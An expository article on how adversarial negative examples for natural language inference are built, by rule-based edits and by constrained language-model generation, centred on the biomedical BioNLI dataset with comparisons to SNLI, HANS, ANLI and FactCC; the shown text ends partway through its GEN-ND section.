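# Rule-based and model-generated adversarial negatives in natural language inference

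## What is an adversarial negative in natural language inference?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a sentence, called the hypothesis, follows from a given text, called the premise. A premise entails a hypothesis when a reader who accepts the premise and has ordinary background knowledge should also accept the hypothesis. Researchers use NLI as a general test of how well software handles meaning, and checking a claim against the article it cites is nearly the same task.

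In natural language inference, a negative is a pair whose hypothesis does not follow from its premise. An adversarial negative is one whose hypothesis resembles a true one. Dataset builders look for these because almost any system can reject random false sentences. They make them either by applying a fixed edit to a true sentence, such as swapping two names, or by having a neural language model write a new one. Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022) used both methods to build *BioNLI*, a biomedical dataset. The classifiers they trained caught nearly all the negatives of some rule types but little more than half of the model-generated ones.

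### Premise, hypothesis and label

Bastan and colleagues took abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, and kept those that end with a conclusion about how one molecule affects another. They used the conclusion as the true hypothesis and the sentences before it as the premise.

One of these abstracts is about how uracil, a building block of RNA, leaves yeast cells. The experimenters found that the cells actively push uracil out. Two metabolic poisons weakened the resulting uracil gradient and lowered the cells' supply of ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. In yeast drained of ATP, changing the ionic conditions that govern the proton gradient across the cell membrane had no detectable effect on uracil transport. The true hypothesis is the experimenters' conclusion that the proton gradient probably does not drive uracil out and that the process may use ATP directly.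 A language model wrote the negative, which describes uracil exit as an active process assisted by both a proton gradient and ATP.

Most of the negative is right. Uracil exit is active, and ATP does seem to be involved. Only the proton gradient is wrong, and a reader finds this out by connecting it with the sentence about ionic conditions, which never uses the word "proton". (In the dataset, each hypothesis also carries entity markers, which are tags around the regulating molecule and the regulated one.)

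A pair is negative if its premise gives no grounds for the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis is true. Many datasets make this explicit with three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented SNLI, a collection of 570,152 pairs, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave the examples of animals being outdoors (entailment), puppies chasing a stick (neutral) and pets sitting on a couch (contradiction).

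BioNLI has only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", so neutral and contradictory hypotheses both get the second label. This loses some information, but it avoids an ambiguity that Bowman and colleagues illustrate with two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same event and are neutral if they do not, but in both cases one does not follow from the other.

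### How a fine-tuned encoder reads a pair

The classifiers that Bastan and colleagues tested are fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into vectors, or lists of numbers, one for each word or word fragment. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) set the pattern that most later encoders follow. They first pretrained their network on a large body of unlabelled text, hiding 15% of the word fragments at random and training it to recover them. Fine-tuning then continues the training on labelled examples of one task.

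For NLI, the software joins premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker at the front and a separator between the two texts. Each fragment enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors, which encode the fragment itself, its position and which text it belongs to. The network then passes the sequence through a stack of layers (12 in the smaller BERT). In each layer, an operation called attention updates the vector at every position using a weighted mix of all the positions in both texts. The vector for "proton" in a hypothesis can therefore reflect a remark about ions in the premise.

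At the top of the stack, the vector at the front marker stands for the whole pair. Call it *C*; in the smaller BERT it holds 768 numbers. One added layer, a weight matrix *W* with a row for each label, turns *C* into a score *s* for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(label *i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

If the classifier gives "does not follow" a score of 1.2 and "follows" a score of 0.4, the probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and it outputs "does not follow". Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the correct label becomes more probable. Bastan and colleagues used two encoders pretrained on biomedical text, PubMedBERT and BioLinkBERT, and fine-tuned only their top three layers.

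This procedure does not force the network to use the premise. If the wording of the hypothesis is enough to predict the label, training will reinforce that method of prediction as readily as any other.

### Recall, false alarms and F1

Suppose a test has ten pairs, five entailed and five negative. Recall on the negatives is the share of them that the classifier labels negative. A false alarm is an entailed pair that it labels negative. Precision is the share of pairs it labels negative that are in fact negative. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores.

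| Classifier | Negatives caught | False alarms | Recall on negatives | F1, negatives | F1, entailed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

A and B have the same recall on negatives, but B answers "negative" 80% of the time regardless of the pair, so it cannot tell negatives from other pairs. C always answers "negative", so its recall is perfect.

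A model can score well on one label by giving that label to almost every pair. The best-known example is in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which tested four NLI models on HANS, a set in which half the pairs are entailed. The models answered "entailment" almost every time, so they were nearly perfect on the entailed half but, in most cases, below 10% on the other half. Testing only on the entailed half would have hidden this failure.

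Bastan and colleagues report F1 for the two labels but only recall for each type of negative. The classifier outputs "negative" without naming a type, so precision can't be calculated for each type. One classifier's recall can still be compared fairly across types, because its false-alarm rate is the same for all of them. But a single recall figure can't be fairly compared with "chance" unless that rate is known. A recall of 0.55 reflects discrimination if the classifier flags 20% of true hypotheses as negative, but not if it flags 55% of them.

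Another remedy is to score matched pairs together. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task on checking scientific claims against tables and figures, in which most claims come with one version of the evidence that supports them and one that does not. Under its pair accuracy measure, a system scores on a pair only if it judges both versions correctly, so classifier C would score zero. One team's system was right on 60.8% of single items but only 26.9% of pairs. But the six top-ranked systems exploited the pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels. The best of them reached 98.1%, against 73.8% for the best system that judged each item separately.

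### Why negatives have to be made

Papers and articles mostly state what their authors believe, so they contain many more true hypotheses than false ones. Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, faced this problem when they built SciFact, a set of 1,409 scientific claims. They derived the claims from sentences that cite other papers, and a cited paper normally supports what the citing sentence says about it. To get refuted claims, they had an expert write negations by hand.

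Negatives that people write tend to carry surface cues, most obviously the word "not", that predict the label without any reasoning from premise to hypothesis. Wadden and colleagues say that their expert took care to avoid "not", and a model that saw only the claims did poorly, which they read as a sign that the negations left no severe cues. Yet *SCITAB* (2023), a later benchmark on scientific tables, reports that 85 of 100 refuted claims sampled from SciFact simply added a negation word such as "not". The two accounts are hard to reconcile, though perhaps 173 refuted training claims were too few for a model to learn the cue.

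In 2018, two groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses in SNLI, a large crowdsourced dataset, with the premises removed. These hypothesis-only classifiers should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 34% of the time. But the simple text classifier of Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67% right. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69% with a neural network and beat the most-common-label guess on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried.

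The cues came from workers taking shortcuts. Asked for a false caption, many reached for "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. Cats turned up in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues also traced some habits to the instructions, whose example of a true caption used the words "animals" and "outdoors". Poliak and colleagues measured how far a word *w* gives away a label *l* by a simple ratio:

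p(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*)

With the same ratio, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, found that 85.2% of hypotheses containing "video games" had the label contradiction.

Classifiers that see both the premise and the hypothesis seemed to benefit from the cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The strongest of three NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

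A high hypothesis-only score shows that the premise was unnecessary, but the classifier may have relied on prior knowledge rather than wording. For example, a classifier pretrained on biomedical papers might reject a false claim about a protein because it conflicts with what those papers report. A low score rules out only cues inside the hypothesis. It doesn't rule out the cue that McCoy and colleagues studied, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words, because a hypothesis-only classifier isn't given the premise.

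Such cues also occur outside crowdsourced data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in hypotheses that language models wrote. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem by having annotators change the table or figure instead of the claim, so the claim is the same under both labels.

### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Some researchers use the term, or a similar one, for a small edit that flips the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowdworkers to revise SNLI pairs without making unnecessary changes. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, one worker changed the hypothesis that the students are indoors to one that they are on a soccer field. BERT, trained on the original pairs, was more than 30 percentage points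 less accurate on pairs with revised premises.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made similar edits by hand for ten datasets but declined to call the edits adversarial. In earlier machine-learning research, an adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's answer changes while the correct answer stays the same. Gardner and colleagues instead changed the correct answer, and they made their edits without consulting a model to avoid building one model's quirks into the test.

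HANS is adversarial in another sense, because it targets a suspected shortcut. McCoy and colleagues thought that NLI models might accept any hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, and they chose this target before running any model on the set. In MultiNLI, their training set, 2,158 training examples fit that rule and only 261 break it. They wrote templates for cases where the rule fails, such as a premise in which the actor pays the doctor, paired with the hypothesis that the doctor paid the actor. BERT scored 0% on sentences that simply swapped subject and object.

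An example can also count as adversarial because a particular model misclassified it. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built the ANLI dataset this way in *Adversarial NLI*. In each of three rounds, they gave crowdworkers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a live model would misclassify. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. When the model erred, other people checked the label, and the researchers discarded examples without an agreed label. Before the next round, they trained a stronger model on the new data. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors.

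Scores on a set like this depend on which model the writers were trying to fool. The BERT model from the first round scored 91.3% on SNLI but 0% on its own round's test set, because the researchers had kept only items that it got wrong. RoBERTa, a stronger encoder trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6% on those items. *Shortcuts or Memorisation* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports an average of 75.2% over the three rounds for Qwen3.8-27B, a later language model prompted without any training on the task.

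BioNLI's rule-based negatives are close to label-flipping edits, though software makes them and no expert checks each one. Its model-generated negatives fit none of the three senses well. For one kind, Bastan and colleagues kept sentences that scored low on an automatic measure of similarity to the real conclusion and that misstated the relation between the two molecules. For another, they used BioLinkBERT, one of the two encoders they later tested, but only to discard sentences too similar to the original. None of this filtering depended on whether a classifier got a sentence wrong. It therefore did not guarantee a score of zero, as ANLI's does, so the low recall on these negatives needs some other explanation.

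## How do rules turn a true hypothesis into a false one?

Software applies a rule that changes one part of a true hypothesis, and the dataset builder assumes the result is false. Usually no person reads the new sentence, so the label's accuracy depends on whether the rule suits the sentence it was applied to.

### BioNLI's seven rules

Bastan and colleagues illustrate their edits on an abstract about abscisic acid (ABA), a plant hormone. ABA raised the pH inside barley cells from 7.11 to 7.30 within 45 minutes, before the cells expressed the gene RAB-16. Blocking the rise strongly reduced the gene's response to ABA, but raising the pH artificially did not switch the gene on. The experimenters concluded that the rise in pH is necessary for ABA to switch on the gene but is not sufficient by itself.

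Two of the rules exchange the tagged entities, here ABA and pH. One swaps the entity names and the other swaps the entity positions. Both turn an ABA-induced increase in pH into a pH-induced increase in ABA. Once the entity markers are gone, the two edited sentences are the same, word for word. Only the tags differ:

| Version | Does the inducing | Its tag | Undergoes the increase | Its tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
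| True conclusion | ABA | regulated | pH | regulator |
| Swapped names | pH | regulated | ABA | regulator |
| Swapped positions | pH | regulator | ABA | regulated |

The definitions of the two rules give no reason to expect a difference in other conclusions. Together the rules produce 4,000 of the 7,126 negatives in BioNLI's test set, so more than half of them are probably pairs of identical English sentences with different tags.

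The tags in this example are also odd, because the true conclusion tags ABA as the regulated entity even though ABA is the inducer. Perhaps the tags refer to the effect of pH on ABA's control of the gene. In the version with the names swapped, the tags match the direction the experimenters found, but the English states the reverse.

Bastan and colleagues think that both kinds of swap are easy to catch because a classifier learns to expect the regulator tag on the subject and the regulated tag on the object. That would explain swapped positions, where the tags change places, but not swapped names, where only the names move. Both swaps also leave a small clue in the wording. The original writes "pH(i)" for intracellular pH, and the swap leaves the "(i)" behind, attached to ABA.

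Swapping cause and effect should make a sentence false, but this fails when the relation holds in both directions. If two proteins activate each other, or if the conclusion says only that they bind, the swapped sentence may be as true as the original. Bastan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their relations are directed but "not necessarily asymmetric".

A third rule replaces one entity with a random entity of the same type from the premise. The paper gives no example for this abstract, but methylamine, a weak base that the experimenters used, would be a plausible substitute for ABA. The edited conclusion would then be that methylamine causes a pH rise that comes before the gene's expression, which is false because methylamine raised the pH but did not induce the gene. If the original conclusion had said only that ABA raises pH, the edited version would also have been true. This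 rule leaves few surface clues because the new name appears in the premise, so a classifier has to check what the experimenters found out about it.

A replacement leaves a much clearer trace when it comes from outside the premise. In the printed example, the increase in pH becomes "integrin-induced". The abstract never mentions integrin, a protein, so the premise gives no grounds for the claim. A classifier can reject this sentence by checking whether the names in the hypothesis appear in the premise, without interpreting either text. The label would be wrong if the software picked a synonym of the original term or a broader term such as "plant hormone".

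Verb negation changes the polarity of one randomly chosen predicate. Here it produces the claim that the increase "is not correlated with and even precedes" the gene's induction, which contradicts the abstract and makes "even" meaningless. The rule usually adds a "not", but it can also remove one. Removing the "not" at the end of the same conclusion would make the pH rise sufficient to cause the gene's expression, which the artificial increases rule out. The rule goes wrong on hedged conclusions. The yeast experimenters in the previous section concluded that uracil exit "may utilize ATP directly". Adding "not" gives "may not utilize ATP directly", which someone who accepts the original could also accept.

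Swapping numbers requires a number in the conclusion, and this conclusion has none except in the gene's name. Suppose it had said that the pH rose within 45 minutes. The rule replaces 45 with any other number from the premise, and its definition doesn't mention units, so the result could be a rise within 7.11 minutes, which is false but odd. The swap can also leave the conclusion true. If the conclusion says that the pH reached at least 7.30, then "at least 7.11" is true too. Because the new number comes from the premise, checking whether it appears there doesn't distinguish it from a correct one.

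The last rule replaces a word on a list of polarity words with its antonym. In the example, the ABA-induced pH increase becomes a decrease, which contradicts the measured rise. The new hypothesis has no added "not" and no name from outside the premise. "Decrease" also occurs in the premise, because other chemicals lowered the pH, so a classifier has to connect the direction of the change with ABA. BioLinkBERT correctly classified 59% of these negatives, compared with 99% of those with a name from outside the premise. The rule could fail if it flipped two words at once, because "less inhibitor leads to more activity" would become "more inhibitor leads to less activity", which describes the same relation.

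How often the seven rules produce wrong labels is unknown. Bastan and colleagues had two biomedical graduate students check a sample of the model-generated negatives, but none of the rule-based ones.

### The same edits on news summaries

Most of BioNLI's rules come from earlier work on automatic summaries, which often contain factual errors. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier, FactCC, to find these errors. They used rules to generate the training data because human labels for a large training set would have cost too much, and crowdworkers hired to label extra test data disagreed too often for their labels to be useful.

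Software generated one dataset from single sentences in CNN and Daily Mail articles. The positives were sentences that follow from their own article, either unchanged or paraphrased by machine translation into another language and back. To make negatives, the software swapped a name or number for another from the article, replaced a pronoun with another of the same grammatical kind, or added or removed "not" after an auxiliary verb. The dataset has 1,003,355 examples, about half of them negative.

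Some of the results are clumsy. Charlton's coach, Guy Luzon, turns into "Charlton coach Bordeaux", because the software treats people, places and institutions as one group. A man's "estranged wife" becomes "your estranged wife" in the middle of a news report.

Kryściński and colleagues also duplicated or deleted words at random in both the positive and negative training examples, to prepare the classifier for the errors of real summarisation software. This has the useful side effect that a damaged sentence is not automatically a negative. In BioNLI, by contrast, the positives are conclusions that scientists wrote and the rule-based negatives are altered copies, so any sign of tampering predicts the label.

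The classifier reached 74.15% accuracy on 503 sentences from real machine-written summaries, which the researchers had labelled themselves. The two labels were weighted equally, so guessing would score 50%. The same BERT model scored 51.51% when trained on MultiNLI and 52.07% when trained on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. For this task, a million mechanical edits were better training data than sentences people had written for related tasks.

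### Templates with both labels

The label is harder to guess from the hypothesis alone in HANS than in either of these. McCoy and colleagues wrote templates and filled them with words instead of editing existing sentences, so they controlled the true hypotheses as well as the false ones. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge." Since the same hypothesis can carry either label, a classifier that ignores the premise cannot tell which label is correct.

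Besides the word-overlap shortcut, they aimed the templates at two narrower versions of it:

- *Subsequence:* accept any unbroken stretch of the premise. This goes wrong on "The doctor near the actor danced", which contains "the actor danced".
- *Constituent:* accept any complete phrase or clause of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not establish that the artist slept.

The dataset has ten templates for each of the three shortcuts, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. With 1,000 examples from each template, it has 30,000 in total. Every noun in the vocabulary could plausibly do or undergo every action, so a model could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd, as it could with "The book read the student". Every verb appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each of the relevant grammatical patterns, so that the test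 would not depend on unfamiliar usage.

BERT was right on 16% of the non-entailed examples for word overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. Its scores also varied a lot between templates for the same shortcut. BERT rejected half the hypotheses taken from a clause after words like "if" and "unless", and 39% of those that rearranged a list of people, but none of those that swapped the roles in a passive sentence. The sentences don't seem too hard for people, since crowdworkers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. Unlike the models, the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed pairs, so the shortcuts probably don't account for human mistakes.

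More training data seemed to fix the failure. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT's score on HANS rose to about 100%. To test whether it had merely memorised the templates, they repeated the training with some of them left out. BERT still correctly labelled 84% of the unseen false hypotheses built on relative clauses. But it scored 0% on true hypotheses with a passive premise, probably because every passive premise in its added training data came with a false hypothesis.

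Encoders trained only on MultiNLI still use word overlap as a shortcut. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose possible shortcuts, then edited each one out of real examples while keeping the meaning, to test whether the classifier's answer changed. Their method found the known word-overlap shortcut without having it specified in advance.

### Edits that should change nothing

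Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from a model's mistakes instead of a suspected shortcut. They read 100 errors by the best sentence encoder then available for MultiNLI. High or low word overlap explained 29% of the errors and negation words explained 13%, while smaller groups involved antonyms and numbers. They then wrote rules to generate many examples of each kind of difficulty.

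For antonyms, the software took a sentence, replaced a noun or adjective with its opposite from the WordNet dictionary, and paired the two sentences as a contradiction. For numbers, it took sentences from algebra problems. For example, if Tim has 350 pounds of cement, he has less than 750 pounds. Changing 350 to another number gives a contradiction, and swapping the sentences in the true pair gives a neutral pair, since someone with less than 750 pounds doesn't necessarily have 350.

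Three people checked 100 antonym pairs and 100 number pairs, a check that few builders of rule-based sets have done. At least two of the three agreed that the antonym pairs were contradictions in 86% of cases, so even a rule that sounds safe can mislabel about one example in seven. For example, replacing "yes" with "no" in "can change the tone of people's voice yes" does not create a contradiction. The annotators found 87% of the antonym pairs grammatical. For the number pairs, agreement with the automatic label was 91%.

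Their other tests add words that don't change the label. If a premise entails a hypothesis, it also entails that hypothesis and a statement that is always true, so they appended "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the MultiNLI development set. In another version they appended "and false is not true", to see whether the word "not" would make models more likely to predict "contradiction".

The model whose errors had been analyzed scored 74.2% on the original set. Its accuracy fell to 47.2% when "and true is true" was added, 39.5% when "and false is not true" was added, 21.2% on numbers and 15.1% on antonyms. Random guessing would give 33%. On the antonym pairs, most errors across the six models tested were false "entailment" answers, presumably because the two sentences shared all but one word.

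Unexpectedly, Naik and colleagues found that adding words with "not" did not increase wrong "contradiction" answers. The models chose "neutral" more often instead, probably because the extra words lowered the overlap between premise and hypothesis. Even when the form of an edit is known, it can fool a model for a reason the edit's designers didn't intend, and the fall in accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

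Training on the edits helped only with those exact edits. One simple model, retrained on examples with "and false is not true", recovered to 68.9% accuracy on that test. Its accuracy dropped to 49.0% when Naik and colleagues changed the phrase to "green is not red".

These models all predate BERT, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. But the approach spread quickly. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI data and models, lists later stress tests for word meaning, definitions and how sentences combine their parts.

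### Searching for broken logic

All the designs so far use edits chosen in advance and apply them regardless of what any classifier does. Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, instead specified a logical law and searched for edits that make a model break it.

One law is that contradiction is symmetric: if sentence *a* contradicts sentence *b*, then *b* contradicts *a*. They measured how badly a model breaks it on a given pair with an inconsistency loss:

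loss = max(0, p(contradiction | *a*, *b*) − p(contradiction | *b*, *a*))

If the model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.95 in one direction and 0.10 in the other, the loss is 0.85. If the two probabilities are equal, the loss is zero. For the other laws, the loss is likewise the probability of the "if" part minus the probability of the "then" part. For example, entailment is transitive. "The girl plays with a red ball" entails "The girl plays with a ball", which entails "The girl plays", so the first sentence must entail the last. When the "if" part has two conditions, as here, its probability is the smaller of the two. If the model gives the two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and gives the entailment from the first sentence to the last 0.3, the loss is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

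The search starts with sentences from the training set or from a language model. It changes a word, deletes a phrase or inserts a phrase from another sentence, and looks for the edits that raise the loss most. A language model is also used to discard sentences that are too improbable, since the search would otherwise produce gibberish. In one example, about a dog swimming in the water and a dog swimming outside, the edit raised the loss from 0.00 to 0.99.

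This method is halfway between a rule and a generator. The edits are small and mechanical, like BioNLI's, but a neural network selects which ones to keep, and the result depends on the model under attack. The search needs no correct label. If a model predicts that *a* contradicts *b* but that *b* doesn't contradict *a*, one of the predictions must be wrong. The search can't identify which one, so it finds errors without producing labelled negatives.

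Minervini and Riedel found that three models were inconsistent even on unedited SNLI training pairs. Contradiction is symmetric, so if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. When run on the pairs in both directions, the models broke this rule in 9.84%, 16.70% and 46.17% of the cases where it applied. The model with the highest rate also classified 23.76% of sentences as not entailing themselves.

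The labelled test set combines the SNLI test pairs on which a model was most inconsistent with the same pairs in reverse, which were labelled by hand. One attention-based model scored 47.40% on a set built from its own 100 worst pairs, partly because the pairs were selected for its inconsistency on them, a selection effect that ANLI shares. After retraining with the inconsistency loss as a penalty, it scored 83.33%. Its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test set rose only from 86.29% to 86.43%, so the usual benchmark would have shown almost none of the improvement.

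### Cheap, controlled and narrow

Kryściński and colleagues describe the cost of additional examples as marginal. Rule-based software can also record each edit it makes. FactCC's software stored the position of each edit in the sentence, which allowed Kryściński and colleagues to train a second version that marks the likely error in a summary. In BioNLI, the record makes it possible to report recall for each type of negative. While a model-written sentence may differ from the true original in many ways, a rule-edited sentence differs in one known way, so a classifier that accepts both the original and the edited sentence has missed that difference.

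Rules can produce only some kinds of error. When Kryściński and colleagues examined FactCC's mistakes, they found that most were failures to detect summaries that violated common sense. People spot such errors easily, but no known fixed edit produces them. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, describes this as a bottleneck for any rule-built training set.

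*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) compared the errors that rules insert with those that summarisation software makes. In summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the real errors typically misdescribed an event, often because the software had combined two sentences. One summary said two boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The rules produced almost no errors about events except by swapping pronouns. Classifiers trained on the rules' edits were over 90% accurate on test data made the same way, but about 75% accurate on real CNN and Daily Mail summaries and near chance on summaries of BBC articles.

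BioNLI's seven rules are narrow in the same way. One can insert a name that the abstract never mentions, such as integrin, but none can add a finding to the conclusion, such as that the pH rise helps barley survive drought, or merge the findings of two experiments.

Awkwardness is a separate problem, and it affects some rules much more than others. Swapping "increase" and "decrease" keeps a sentence grammatical, but "is not correlated with and even precedes" reads like a mistake even to someone who knows no plant biology. Bastan and colleagues suspected that transformers might easily detect their simple edits, so they had a language model write the rest of their negatives.

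## How do language models write false hypotheses?

Language models make factual mistakes even when they aren't asked to, and GEN, the simpler of BioNLI's two neural methods, uses these mistakes as false hypotheses. Bastan and colleagues gave a model each abstract without its last sentence, had it write a conclusion, and kept some of the incorrect ones. Their other method, GEN-ND, steers the same model towards particular words as it writes.

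### GEN: collecting a model's own mistakes

The model came from a summarisation project by an overlapping team. In *SuMe*, Bastan, Shankar and colleagues (2022) gave models the body of an abstract and the names of its two main molecules. The models had to output the relation between the molecules, positive or negative, followed by a sentence explaining how it comes about. The dataset has about 22,000 abstracts. The best of the five models they tried was SciFive, a version of the general text-to-text model T5 that its developers had trained on scientific writing. It identified the relation with an F1 of 79%.

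The model's sentences were much less reliable. Biomedical experts read 100 sentences that it wrote after extra pretraining on 611,000 other abstracts with conclusions. In 79% of cases the sentence explained a relation between the right molecules, in 53% the abstract supported it, and in 58% it was scientifically correct. Only 32% met all three criteria.

Some of the mistakes are subtle. One abstract's conclusion is that the hormone ANF increases the filtration rate of individual kidney units and blunts a feedback response. The model's version keeps the blunted feedback and the higher pressure that goes with it, but has the filtration rate decreasing. Crude mistakes appear among the 100 sentences least similar to the real conclusions, where 35 left out one of the two molecules, 24 gave the wrong mechanism and 19 reversed the relation.

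To turn this into a source of negatives, Bastan and colleagues first had to stop the model from remembering the answers, because many of the abstracts in BioNLI were also in its training data. They used five-fold cross-validation:

1. Split the abstracts into five parts.
2. Train the model on four parts, with their real conclusions.
3. Have it write conclusions for the fifth part, which it has not seen.
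4. Repeat until each part has been the unseen one.

They then kept a sentence only if the model had named the wrong relation and the sentence scored below 0.45 against the real conclusion on BLEURT, a neural measure of how similar two sentences are in meaning. A sentence with the wrong relation is probably false, and the similarity limit removes any remaining paraphrases of the real conclusion.

The limit is quite strict and probably removes about half of the sentences with the wrong relation, which averaged 0.45 in the SuMe experiments, compared with 0.50 for sentences with the right one. It also removes near misses. A sentence that copies the real conclusion except for one reversed verb would make an excellent adversarial negative, but it might well score above 0.45. The sentences that remain tend to differ from the conclusion in several ways.

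The method yielded 216 negatives from 13,489 abstracts. If the model names the wrong relation about one time in five, more than a thousand candidates should have met both conditions, and it is unclear why so few did.

Neither condition requires comparing the sentence with the premise. The abstract may support a sentence that looks nothing like its official conclusion, since most abstracts report more than one finding.

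### How NeuroLogic decoding steers a sentence

GEN relies on mistakes the model happens to make. GEN-ND uses constrained decoding, in which software steers text generation to include or avoid specified words. Lu, West and colleagues (2020) introduced the algorithm in *NeuroLogic Decoding* to get models to follow instructions such as "use all of these ingredients and no others".

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Always taking the most probable next token can lead to a poor sentence, so most systems use beam search. Beam search extends each of *k* unfinished sentences with every possible next token, keeps the *k* most probable results, and repeats.

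Lu and colleagues add a logical formula over words. For a recipe it might be:

("beef" ∨ "steak") ∧ "garlic" ∧ ¬"pork"

The recipe must mention beef or steak, must mention garlic and must not mention pork. Each part joined by ∧ ("and") is a clause. Any combination of required and banned phrases can be rewritten in this form. As the sentence grows, every clause is in one of four states:

- *Unsatisfied, but still possible:* no required word has appeared yet.
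- *Unsatisfied for good:* the clause only bans words, and a banned one has appeared.
- *Satisfied for now:* the banned word has not appeared, but it still could.
- *Satisfied for good:* a required word has appeared, and nothing written later can undo that.

At each step the algorithm prunes, groups and selects. Pruning discards every candidate with a clause that is unsatisfied for good, then drops candidates that are too improbable or satisfy too few clauses. Next, the algorithm groups the survivors by which clauses they have satisfied for good. Within each group it ranks them by a score:

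*s* = *P* + *λ* · max(|*â*| / |*a*|)

*P* is the probability from the language model, *a* is a required phrase that the sentence has not yet completed, and *â* is the part of that phrase already at the end of the sentence. A sentence ending in "apple" has half of "apple tree", so it gets half of the bonus *λ*. The algorithm then fills the beam by taking the best candidate from each group in turn.

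This example works through one step with made-up probabilities. The sentence must contain "uracil" and "proton gradient" and must not contain "ATP". The beam can hold three partial sentences and currently holds two, "Uracil leaves yeast using" and "Yeast keeps a proton", which the model rates as equally probable. *λ* is 0.1, and pruning keeps the four most probable candidates that do not contain "ATP".

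| Candidate | *P* | Satisfied for good | Bonus | *s* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast keeps a proton pump | 0.45 | nothing | 0 | 0.45 | kept |
| Uracil leaves yeast using ATP | 0.40 | "uracil" | – | – | discarded, banned word |
| Uracil leaves yeast using energy | 0.28 | "uracil" | 0 | 0.28 | beaten within its group |
| Uracil leaves yeast using proton | 0.25 | "uracil" | 0.05 | 0.30 | kept |
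| Yeast keeps a proton gradient | 0.20 | "proton gradient" | 0 | 0.20 | kept |
| Uracil leaves yeast using sodium | 0.02 | "uracil" | – | – | discarded, too improbable |

Ordinary beam search would have kept the first three rows. One of those breaks the ban, and none contains "proton gradient" or is partway through it. NeuroLogic decoding instead keeps one sentence from each group. The bonus lets "proton" beat "energy", and the grouping keeps "energy" from pushing out "gradient", the only candidate that already has the harder phrase. On the next step, the model can add "gradient" to "Uracil leaves yeast using proton" and satisfy the whole formula. When the sentences are finished, the algorithm outputs the highest-scoring one among those that satisfy the most clauses.

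NeuroLogic decoding still doesn't guarantee that the output meets every constraint, because the beam may never contain a sentence that does. Lu and colleagues tested it on CommonGen, where a model must write an everyday sentence using a few given words. A fine-tuned GPT-2 included 82.2% of the words with ordinary beam search and 97.7% with NeuroLogic decoding. Earlier constrained decoders also reached about 97%, but their sentences matched human-written ones less closely than those from ordinary beam search, while NeuroLogic's matched them more closely. This is useful for making adversarial negatives, because the model has to work the required words into a sentence that reads naturally.

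### GEN-ND: three sets of constraints

Bastan and colleagues applied this decoder to the model from GEN, with constraints on the tagged entities. The required phrase includes the tags, so a constraint can specify both a molecule and its role.

In the first set, if the real conclusion tags one molecule as the regulator and another as the regulated entity, the output must contain both molecules with their tags swapped. A sentence becomes a negative only if it satisfies both constraints.

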